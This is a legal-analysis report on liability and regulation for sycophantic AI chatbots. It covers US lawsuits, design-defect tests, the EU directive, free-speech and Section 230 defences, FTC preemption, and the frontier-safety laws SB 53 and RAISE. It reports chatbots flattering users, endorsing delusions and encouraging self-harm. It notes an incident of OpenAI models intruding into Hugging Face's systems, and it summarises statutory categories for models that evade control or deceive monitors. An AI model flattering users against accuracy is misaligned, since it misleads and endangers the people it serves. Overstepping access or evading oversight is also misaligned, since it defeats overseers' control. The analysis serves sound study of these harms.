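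Flattery could fall on either side of her distinction, since telling a user he is a genius is expression, while training a model that agrees with almost everyone is design. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reads the ruling as covering how the system interacts with users, including its defaults and its lack of safeguards. A plaintiff would therefore do better to challenge the model's general tendency to agree and cite their own conversations as an example. The company could still raise free-speech and platform-immunity defences.

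Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026. The court dismissed it and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also agreed in principle to settle other families' suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides linked*, 2026). The 90 days ended in April, and there is no sign that anyone reopened Garcia's case. Other judges can follow Conway's ruling but don't have to.

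### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had started using ChatGPT as a study aid (Tyson & Mendes). Lawyers for seven other plaintiffs, including Brooks, asked the court to coordinate their cases with the Raines'. They wrote that the suits blamed ChatGPT's design for fostering dependency through features including persistent memory, human-like empathy and "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions".

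OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. The company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)).

The Raines opposed coordination, but the judge included their case and paused all twelve, including arguments about whether the complaints were legally sufficient, until a coordination judge took over. That month, Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* noted that the court had not yet decided duty, defect or causation in the Raine case, and no ruling on them appears to have followed. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that represents many of the plaintiffs, filed four more suits with its partners in October and expects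 them to join the coordinated cases.

The California court may also have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Judges have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 one California judge found Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge examined individual features of several platforms to see which resembled products.

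Plaintiffs could still win if a court ruled that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) cite another 2023 California ruling, which held that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue. In March 2026 a jury found that Instagram and YouTube were negligently designed and operated, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in a plaintiff's harm. But without strict liability, the ChatGPT plaintiffs would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

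### Two tests for a defective design

Under the **consumer-expectation test**, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The Raines rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The test would also suit the teacher's situation, since few people would expect a chatbot to endorse a delusion and then agree that medication was the problem.

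The consumer-expectations test has two weaknesses in flattery cases. First, as people learn that chatbots flatter, they may come to expect it, and a company could argue that its chatbot therefore performs as users expect. Second, California courts reserve the test for products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Jurors may know what they expect from a chatbot's advice, but OpenAI could argue that how much agreement is safe is a technical question.

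Under the **risk-benefit test**, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. In many states, the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical version that would have reduced the danger without making the product much worse or too expensive. California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

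A plaintiff could propose several alternatives to a flattering model:

- **An earlier version.** The family of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, blames his illness and death on ChatGPT after its upgrade to GPT-4o (McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025)). This makes the previous model an obvious comparison. For the sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI showed that an alternative was practical when it restored the previous version in about a day.
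- **A later version.** GPT-5, for example, scored much lower than GPT-4o for open praise. Many US courts don't let plaintiffs use a later improvement to prove that the original was defective, though they may allow it as evidence that a safer design was possible. California does allow it in strict-liability cases.
- **The same model with different instructions.** Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version would be a cheap alternative, though OpenAI would count users' lower satisfaction with it as a lost benefit.

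Brooks would have trouble citing the earlier version as a better alternative, because OpenAI had already restored it before his conversations in May. He would probably need to show that OpenAI could have built a franker model than the one it restored.

National Law Review raises another difficulty, quoting Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses particular words. A plaintiff therefore can't identify the faulty line of code. This is less of a problem in a claim about sycophancy than in one about a single strange reply, because an expert can compare how two versions of a model behave without understanding their internal workings.

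Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* proposes a suitable test for sycophancy. A tester gives the model the same facts twice and changes only the answer the user seems to want. The tester then changes a fact that should affect the answer. The model is sycophantic if its conclusion changes with the user's wishes but not with that fact. The test also treats automatic disagreement as a defect, so a developer couldn't pass by making its chatbot contradict everyone. Testers should repeat it over whole conversations, because a model may answer one question well but drift towards agreement later.

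The proposal grew out of a case about legal advice. After her lawyer refused to reopen a settlement, Graciela Dela Torre asked ChatGPT whether he was gaslighting her, and it said yes. She dismissed her lawyers and allegedly used ChatGPT to help with dozens of court filings. Nippon Life, the insurer on the other side, is now suing OpenAI and wants a court to stop ChatGPT from practising law in Illinois. Stanford Law School warns that such an order would be unworkable without a specified way to measure compliance.

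### Proving that flattery caused the injury

Even a plaintiff who proves that a less sycophantic model was available must show that it would have made a difference to her. She can use her chat logs to show that the chatbot flattered her. An expert can send the same messages to the alternative model many times and compare its replies with those she received. But she would probably have written something different after the first franker reply, so the comparison becomes less reliable with each turn.

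The plaintiff must also show that franker replies would probably have prevented the injury. If flattery raised the rate of psychotic episodes among users from 7 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000, three of every ten people affected would have stayed well without it. Each of the ten would then have a 30% chance of having been injured by flattery, which is below the "more likely than not" standard in civil cases. Flattery would have to more than double the rate before statistics alone could prove an individual claim, and no study has measured this effect.

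Plaintiffs therefore need evidence about the injured user's own life. A family in one of the October suits says their 15-year-old son had no history of mental health problems, and that police found no family or emotional cause for his suicide (Tech Justice Law (2026)). This helps rule out other explanations, as Brooks's lack of psychiatric history does. A previous illness doesn't automatically defeat a claim, because US law generally holds defendants responsible for making a vulnerable person worse. The teacher could point to his years of taking medication reliably to show what changed.

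Causation can differ even between two people harmed after the same conversations. A man killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced his paranoia for months, and their estates sued separately. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the son's case while a state court heard the mother's. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused her death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his, and that OpenAI might have known about one risk but not the other (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

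### Failure to warn and negligence

In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the company knew or should have known about a danger and didn't tell users enough about it. OpenAI published two accounts of sycophancy in the spring of 2025, so it would struggle to deny that it knew about the problem after that. A useful warning would have told users that ChatGPT tends to agree with them, perhaps more so in long conversations.

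The plaintiff usually has to show that a warning would have changed the outcome. That is difficult for someone like the teacher, who might have trusted the chatbot more than a notice on the screen. A warning before he first used it would have been more likely to work. Such a warning might also have led the café owner to consult an accountant, but her loss was only financial.

Negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care. OpenAI admitted that it had no pre-release test for sycophancy and that it released the April update despite its testers' doubts. That admission would be powerful evidence for someone injured during the few days the update was live. Brooks could argue that OpenAI had even less excuse in May, because it had just explained the danger publicly.

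OpenAI may dispute that it owed injured users a duty. In a suit over the shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The argument is less persuasive when the injured person is the user, because all of that person's messages went to OpenAI's system.

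Florida's Attorney General makes similar claims on the state's behalf, accusing OpenAI of negligence, gross negligence, defective design and failure to warn, in addition to unfair practices. The design count uses both tests. The state alleges that ordinary users wouldn't expect ChatGPT to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, or to cause addiction and cognitive decline in teenagers. It doesn't make the same argument about ChatGPT endorsing users' delusions, although it could have.

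Florida's alternative designs are also vague. One is a chatbot without the "harm-causing features" described elsewhere in the complaint. The other is that OpenAI should have listened to its safety researchers and kept their teams, which would be better management but is not a product design. A jury could more easily compare ChatGPT with a version given specific instructions to resist flattery. The negligence count is more relevant to testing because it treats inadequate safety testing as a breach of duty in itself.

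### Test results as evidence

These lawsuits can affect how developers test for sycophancy even if no court orders them to test for it. Private plaintiffs, like the states, can obtain internal evaluations through discovery. Courts can also make companies hand over conversations. In April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers the chat logs of a former boyfriend she feared, and allowed it only days to do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

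A developer that tests its model and fixes the problems it finds has a good defence to a negligence claim. If it finds a serious problem and ignores it, it has created evidence for the plaintiff and might have to pay punitive damages. Not testing is a poor way to avoid this risk, because not knowing about a defect generally doesn't defeat a strict design-defect claim, and a jury could decide that a careful company would have tested.

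Companies may still avoid putting bad test results in writing. They could discuss results only in meetings, or have lawyers commission the tests and then claim that the findings are confidential. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, but that duty doesn't require it to create new ones. Baker McKenzie, a law firm that advises businesses, tells chatbot companies to assess and document their systems before lawsuits force them to.

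A standard public test would make secrecy less useful to companies, because a plaintiff's expert could run it without the company's help as long as the model was still available. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, so experts in the older cases will probably need a court order to test it. Settlements also limit what the public learns. Garcia's case settled before a trial could reveal what Character.AI knew about its design.

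### The revised EU directive

EU member states must apply the revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, from 9 December 2026. It covers only products placed on the market after that date, so claims over 2025 versions of ChatGPT fall under the older rules, which didn't clearly cover software.

The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. A chatbot company therefore can't avoid the directive by calling its software a service, but it may argue that the directive excludes information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The teacher could reply that a chatbot generates advice rather than merely carrying it as a newspaper does, and that his complaint is about how the software behaves.

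The directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which would help someone like Brooks if a doctor diagnosed a condition. Loneliness or hurt feelings wouldn't be enough without a diagnosis. The directive doesn't cover the café owner's loss because it is purely financial.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses and the needs of the intended users. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by updates under their control, so a company couldn't avoid liability by showing that its chatbot was safe at launch.

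The biggest change for injured users is in how they can prove their case:

- **Evidence.** A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- **Safety rules.** The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury. A breach of the AI Act's ban on manipulation might qualify.
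- **Causation.** If the product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- **Complexity.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

The company can rebut all these presumptions. The last one would probably help the teacher most, because doctors have not yet established that delusions are a typical result of flattery. He would still need medical evidence and his chat logs.

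Companies can normally defend themselves by proving that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. That defence would be weak for sycophancy, because researchers were measuring it by 2023. The disclosure rules also give developers a reason to keep good test records, since a company that withholds them could lose the argument about defectiveness.

### When the company can't pay

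An injured user can win in court and still receive very little if the company has no money. Character.AI, once valued at over $1 billion, faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. In August 2024 it announced a $2.7 billion deal to license its technology to Google, according to allegations summarised by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

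Bankruptcy generally halts lawsuits against the company. Lenders whose loans are secured on its assets are paid first, and injured users share what is left with other creditors. A buyer can often acquire the assets without taking on the old debts. In its December announcement, Character.AI says its service will keep running and user data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The chatbot could therefore continue under a new owner while people it had injured were left with claims against a company that couldn't pay them.

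Garcia tried to avoid this problem by suing Google as well. Google argued that it neither made nor distributed the app, but Judge Conway kept it in the case. The EU directive gives claimants a clearer option. Under it, the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and software counts as a component. If flattery from a small companion app made a user seriously ill, the user could sue the developer of the underlying model, provided the fault lay in the model and not in instructions added by the app's maker.

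## Free speech, platform immunity and federal preemption as limits on US action

A developer accused of harmful flattery in the US can raise three defences that don't depend on whether the flattery hurt anyone. It can argue that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's replies as speech, that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields it from liability for them, or that federal law overrides the state rule it allegedly broke. Judges have tested these arguments mostly in social media cases, so their strength here depends largely on how closely a chatbot resembles a social media feed.

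### Whose speech a compliment is

New York couldn't fine a human tutor for telling a pupil that she is a born writer. A developer would argue that the sentence is equally protected when a chatbot produces it. The usual reply is that speech needs a speaker, and nobody at the company chose those words. The developer can answer that its staff chose the training data and wrote the rules for the model's behaviour. It can also rely on the pupil's right to receive information.

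In May 2025, in the Garcia case over a teenager's death, Judge Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She wrote that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model qualify. The case settled before she had to return to the question.

The Supreme Court left a similar question open in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It treated a platform's moderation of posts as expression, but didn't decide whether a feed that only responds to what each user does is also expression. Judge Edward Davila took up that question in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), after Meta, TikTok and Google asked him to block a California law that bars them from showing minors feeds based on the minors' personal data without a parent's consent. The companies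 said their feeds express a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting".

Davila disagreed, calling such a feed "merely a mirror" of the user's own interests. Employees had told the algorithms to maximise engagement, but he didn't consider that choice expressive either. He contrasted it with moderation rules, in which people decide that certain content, such as hate speech, is bad and exclude it.

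A sycophantic chatbot similarly reflects its users, because it gives them the answer they seem to want. OpenAI's claim that the flattery was an accident of training may help it under statutes that require a purpose. Under Davila's reasoning, however, the claim undermines a free-speech defence, because OpenAI can hardly say it meant to express something it produced by accident. A developer that deliberately gave its companion app an adoring personality would have a stronger free-speech argument, but its defence would be weaker on almost every other point.

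The comparison is limited, partly because a chatbot writes new sentences rather than arranging other people's posts as a feed does. Davila also stressed that minors could still search for any video they wanted, but a pupil whose chatbot may not praise her cannot find that praise by searching. His ruling is also preliminary. He again refused to block the law later in August, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, and in September the companies took their case to a federal appeals court (MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026)).

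### A ban, a warning and a duty to test

**A ban on flattery** is the most vulnerable of the three to a free-speech challenge. Whether a reply breaks New York's new law depends on its content, so a court that treats chatbot output as speech would probably apply strict scrutiny. The state would then have to prove that the ban serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Protecting children is a compelling interest, but the ban also covers harmless compliments, and the best experiments on flattery didn't study children. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed correlation rather than causation.

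New York could reply that it regulates a product feature, since its statute forbids any "design feature" that generates flattery. That argument probably wouldn't help much, because nobody can tell whether a feature is unlawful without reading what it generates. Arkansas tried something similar with a law against social media designs and algorithms that companies know to be harmful. A federal judge blocked it in December 2025 because it restricted too much protected speech (Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025)). The Arkansas law at least specified the harms it was meant to prevent, including suicide and eating disorders (KTLO's *Judge temporarily blocks Arkansas Social Media Liability Law* (2025)), while New York's flattery clause doesn't specify any.

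States have a better precedent in Minnesota, which fines companies up to $500,000 per violation if their AI tools create fake nude images of real people. xAI challenged the law on free-speech grounds. A judge refused to suspend it while the case continues, though he called the constitutional issues "complex". xAI said it would seek review in the appeals court (MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026)). The judge relied on "undisputed harm" to the people in the pictures and also thought xAI had sued too late. A state defending a flattery ban would find it much harder to show undisputed harm.

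Washington's narrower clause on excessive praise is easier to defend. It still regulates what the chatbot says, but it catches fewer innocent remarks.

New York's law also requires adults to prove their age before an operator may offer them a chatbot that flatters them, and courts disagree about how far states can restrict access to online services to protect minors. In February, a federal judge blocked Virginia's limits on children's access to social media (Bissell (2026), *Court Hits Pause on Virginia's Social Media Restrictions for Minors*). In June, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Ohio's social media law for minors. Masnick attacks that decision as "moral panic" in Masnick and Gellis's *Netchoice stories*.

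**A compelled warning** is legally safer if it sticks to facts. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has let governments require businesses to state plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell. A notice that the user is talking to an AI easily qualifies. But in November 2025 a federal judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked a Colorado law that required social media companies to tell minors about the health effects of using their services (Mealey's *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (2025)). A representative of NetChoice, the trade group that sued, said the government can't force private speakers to adopt its position on "important and controversial topics" (Beecher Local's *NetChoice scores legal win in social media warning lawsuit* (2025)). In an earlier case, Davila had also blocked a disclosure requirement in the California law on feeds.

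A state that wants a sycophancy warning should therefore avoid claims about psychological effects. A warning that "this chatbot may damage your relationships" invites the same challenge as Colorado's notice. It would be much easier to defend a test result, such as "In a standard test, this chatbot abandoned a correct answer in 30 of 100 cases when the user objected," if the test is sound.

**A duty to test** is the least exposed to legal challenge, because running an evaluation isn't speech and the developer can still release whatever it likes. The risk comes when the state also requires a report. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld an order blocking a state requirement that online businesses assess in writing how their services might expose children to harmful content. The court thought this forced companies to give opinions on a contested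 subject. California's SB 1119, which includes risk assessments for companion chatbots, could face the same objection. Requiring developers to report the score on a fixed test would be safer than requiring them to say whether a chatbot manipulates children.

California has had more success requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend that law because xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)).

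A state could also regulate training directly, for instance by forbidding developers to reward a model for keeping minors in conversation. Such a rule would apply whatever the chatbot says, and Davila's view that maximising engagement isn't expressive would support it. Developers would answer that training determines output, so restricting training also restricts output. They could cite a 1983 Supreme Court decision striking down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers use. Their argument would be much stronger if the rule set a maximum sycophancy score for release.

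These limits do little to protect a company's advertisements, because the First Amendment doesn't cover misleading commercial claims. This gives states another reason to sue OpenAI over its claims about ChatGPT's safety rather than over ChatGPT's replies to users.

### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim generally has to sue the user. A service loses this protection if it is responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing the information.

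A chatbot's developer appears to be responsible for what the chatbot writes. If a café owner shares her business plan and the chatbot replies that "the numbers look solid," she supplied the plan, but the model generated that sentence. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and so falls outside Section 230's protection. His remark isn't binding, but it follows the statute's wording closely.

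Developers can reply that a model only recombines what other people wrote, in its training data and in the user's prompts. This argument has some appeal in a sycophancy case, because Allan Brooks brought the mathematical ideas and ChatGPT agreed with them. But his complaint is about the agreement, which he didn't write. Developers can also reply that the chatbot is a neutral tool that produces whatever the user asks for. That is hard to reconcile with a model that tends to approve even when the user has asked for an honest opinion.

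The defence is more plausible for companies that didn't build the model. A small company that runs a companion app on another developer's model could argue that the developer provided the flattering text. A company whose users design the app's characters could argue that the text came from the user who told a character to adore everyone. The first argument would have an odd result, because it would protect the company that sold the flattery to the user and leave the model's developer exposed to liability.

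No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own words, and Character Technologies didn't rely on it when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss the Garcia case. The most useful recent ruling for plaintiffs came in social media litigation in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit rejected an early appeal by Meta. It held that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't give immunity from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). About 2,400 addiction suits could therefore go ahead, though the judges didn't decide whether Section 230 defeats them (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). If courts apply the same rule to chatbots, a developer that loses on Section 230 at the start of a case can't halt the case with an immediate appeal, and plaintiffs can proceed to request its test results.

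### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, but this one directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" laws, especially those that compel models to alter truthful outputs or that require disclosures which could violate the First Amendment (*New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025)). A law requiring a sycophancy warning could be among them.

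The order directed the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Zweifel-Keegan). The FTC published a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026 after a 2–0 vote and took comments until the end of that month. It doesn't appear to have adopted a final version.

The FTC assumes that consumers expect AI systems to put accuracy first, so a company that deliberately steers its system towards another aim without clearly telling users may be deceiving them. According to the passage reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), this applies even if the company does so to comply with state law. The FTC's main example is Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, which it considers "impliedly preempted"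 wherever it conflicts with federal rules.

Federal law normally preempts a state law by implication when a company can't obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress wanted. Twenty-one attorneys general, led by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), replied that only Congress or the courts can declare a state law preempted, and that the FTC concedes the FTC Act contains no express preemption. They also rejected the idea that models have a neutral output that states might distort, since developers shape every model through data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

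Some of those who doubt that the FTC can preempt state AI laws are themselves wary of state regulation. Jung (2026), a lawyer for the think tank TechFreedom, makes the case against the agency in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*. TechFreedom (2026) adds that earlier FTC policy statements summarised decided cases, whereas none of the agency's AI cases seems to have produced a ruling on the merits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with the FTC that state AI laws can raise free-speech problems, but wants the agency to show restraint about its own powers too. The states have the stronger argument, because a policy statement tells companies how the FTC intends to enforce the law, and a judge can ignore the agency's view of preemption.

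### Whether less flattery means less truth

The FTC's theory about altering truthful output threatens sycophantic chatbots more than it threatens the states that want to restrain them. When a chatbot abandons the correct answer, Saturn, because a user insists on Jupiter, its output becomes less accurate. A rule against that behaviour would make the output more accurate, as Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first instructions did, so it would be strange to say that the rule alters truthful output.

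The FTC could even use its theory against sycophancy. The agency describes a developer that pursues an undisclosed aim at the expense of accuracy, and winning approval could be such an aim. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC also cites a developer's finding that people accept AI outputs without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time. That finding would help the café owner explain why she didn't get a second opinion.

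A developer would reply that the FTC is concerned with deliberate steering and doesn't treat hallucinations alone as deception, so accidental sycophancy shouldn't count as deception either. This argument is weak for a company that measured the problem and released the model anyway. The attorneys general object to the FTC's broad exemption for hallucinations because developers may eventually be able to design them away. Developers can already design away at least some sycophancy, so the same objection applies to it.

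The FTC's complaint does fit some badly drafted rules. New York's ban covers deserved praise, so a chatbot might have to withhold a true statement about an excellent essay. A developer worried about penalties might train its model to contradict teenagers who are right. Even if New York's regulations don't exempt accurate praise, a company could comply with both laws by telling young New Yorkers that its chatbot doesn't give compliments, because the FTC accepts that clear disclosure can prevent deception.

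### Lawsuits and bills in Washington

The Justice Department has supported one challenge to a state AI law, xAI's suit against Colorado, according to Stateline. In April 2026 a judge temporarily barred Colorado from enforcing the law while he considered xAI's request for an injunction (NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado's New AI Law* (2026)). The legislature then repealed the disputed provision and passed a revised law in May. The court set no precedent on truthful outputs, but other states may have learned that a federal challenge can push a legislature into rewriting its law.

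Only Congress can settle the matter, and it hasn't. A bipartisan House draft from June would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft reported in September would also override them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Trump's order also called for a legislative proposal, but one that would leave state child-safety laws in place. That exception would cover most of the existing rules on flattery, which protect minors, but not a state law meant to protect adults such as the café owner.

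The House draft targets state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A duty to test models before release seems more likely to count as such a law than a ban on flattering customers. If Congress passed a similar bill, states could lose testing duties, which are the safest kind of rule under the First Amendment, while keeping flattery bans, which are the most likely to fail a First Amendment challenge.

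## What frontier-safety rules require, and whether sycophancy falls under them

Frontier-safety laws contain some of the testing duties that Congress may override. California and New York have passed such laws, and so has Illinois, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU has its own version, which works in broadly the same way. Computing power largely determines which models the rules cover. Developers must publish a framework explaining which dangers they look for, assess their models for them, and report serious incidents, or risk a fine. None of these regimes was written with sycophancy in mind, so whether it is covered depends on how each one defines danger.

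### California's definition of catastrophe

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (text reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

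A developer of that size must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the danger and how it uses outside testers. When it releases a new or "substantially modified" model, it must publish a summary of its assessments and their results. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

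Under SB 53, the developer sets its own thresholds and must follow its own framework. The law doesn't specify which tests to run or what result is too dangerous, and it gives the state no power to block a release.

All of this concerns "catastrophic risk", which has two parts. One is scale. The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in "a single incident". The other is what the model does. It must do at least one of these things:

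- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight"
- evade the control of its developer or user

The café owner's $30,000 loss is far below the $1 billion threshold, and losses can be added together only if they come from a single incident. The retired teacher who stopped his medication is one injured person, which is also too few. If 60 people had psychotic episodes after the same update, a court might treat the update as a single incident, but the state would still have to show that the model did something on the list. The list doesn't include encouraging suicide, which is a separate crime from murder in California.

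Theft is the closest match because it includes theft "by false pretense". If a chatbot flattered people into paying $20 a month for help with worthless ideas, about 4.2 million of them would have to pay for a year before the losses passed $1 billion. The state would also have to prove that the chatbot committed something like fraud, even if its developer says the flattery was accidental.

A bereaved family might find the separate definition of a critical safety incident more promising. It includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", with no minimum number of victims, and the law doesn't define loss of control. The family could argue that a developer has lost control of a model that encourages suicide against its written rules. The developer would answer that it still has control because it can correct or withdraw the model at any time, and that seems the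 more natural reading.

Another type of incident involves a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, so flattering a customer doesn't qualify. Legislators also narrowed the reporting duty while considering the bill, limiting some types of incident "to those that actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

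Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations.

A developer could make sycophancy subject to SB 53 by adding a sycophancy test to its framework, because it can be penalised for not following that framework. The developer might still argue that the law enforces only the parts of the framework about catastrophic risk. Developers don't have to include a sycophancy test, and the risk of a penalty gives them a reason not to.

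### What the computing threshold leaves out

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the model. Halving the reinforcement learning would bring the total down to 9.5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

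Many leading models apparently fall below that threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has since clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so counting that compute would not push those models over the threshold.

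Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53 if it has trained at least one model above the threshold. But the duty to publish assessments applies to each model separately, so millions of people could be using a Claude model for which California requires no risk summary. Whistleblower protection is broader and covers catastrophic risks from any foundation model the company develops, regardless of size.

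In August, a state emergency-services official told a legislative hearing that the intrusion by OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reported. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the incident wasn't covered because of the law's computing threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering that threshold to 10^25 FLOPs, which McCandlish expects would affect Anthropic more than most companies.

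California may well change the law. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks the narrower approach was a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI opposed SB 53 but, after the hack, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

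A lower threshold would help less with sycophancy, because small models flatter people too. Yang et al. and Yao et al. found sycophancy in models with three to eight billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need roughly 7 × 10^23 operations, which is under 1% of California's threshold and about 7% of the one Anthropic proposes. A companion app built on such a model could fall outside SB 53 however sycophantic it was.

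### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The original version required developers to guard against "critical harm". The amendment replaced that requirement with a framework for "catastrophic risk", the term California uses (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

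New York and California now define catastrophic risk the same way and require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They also use the same computing and revenue thresholds (Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). Ordinary sycophancy therefore falls outside New York's law for the same reasons it falls outside California's.

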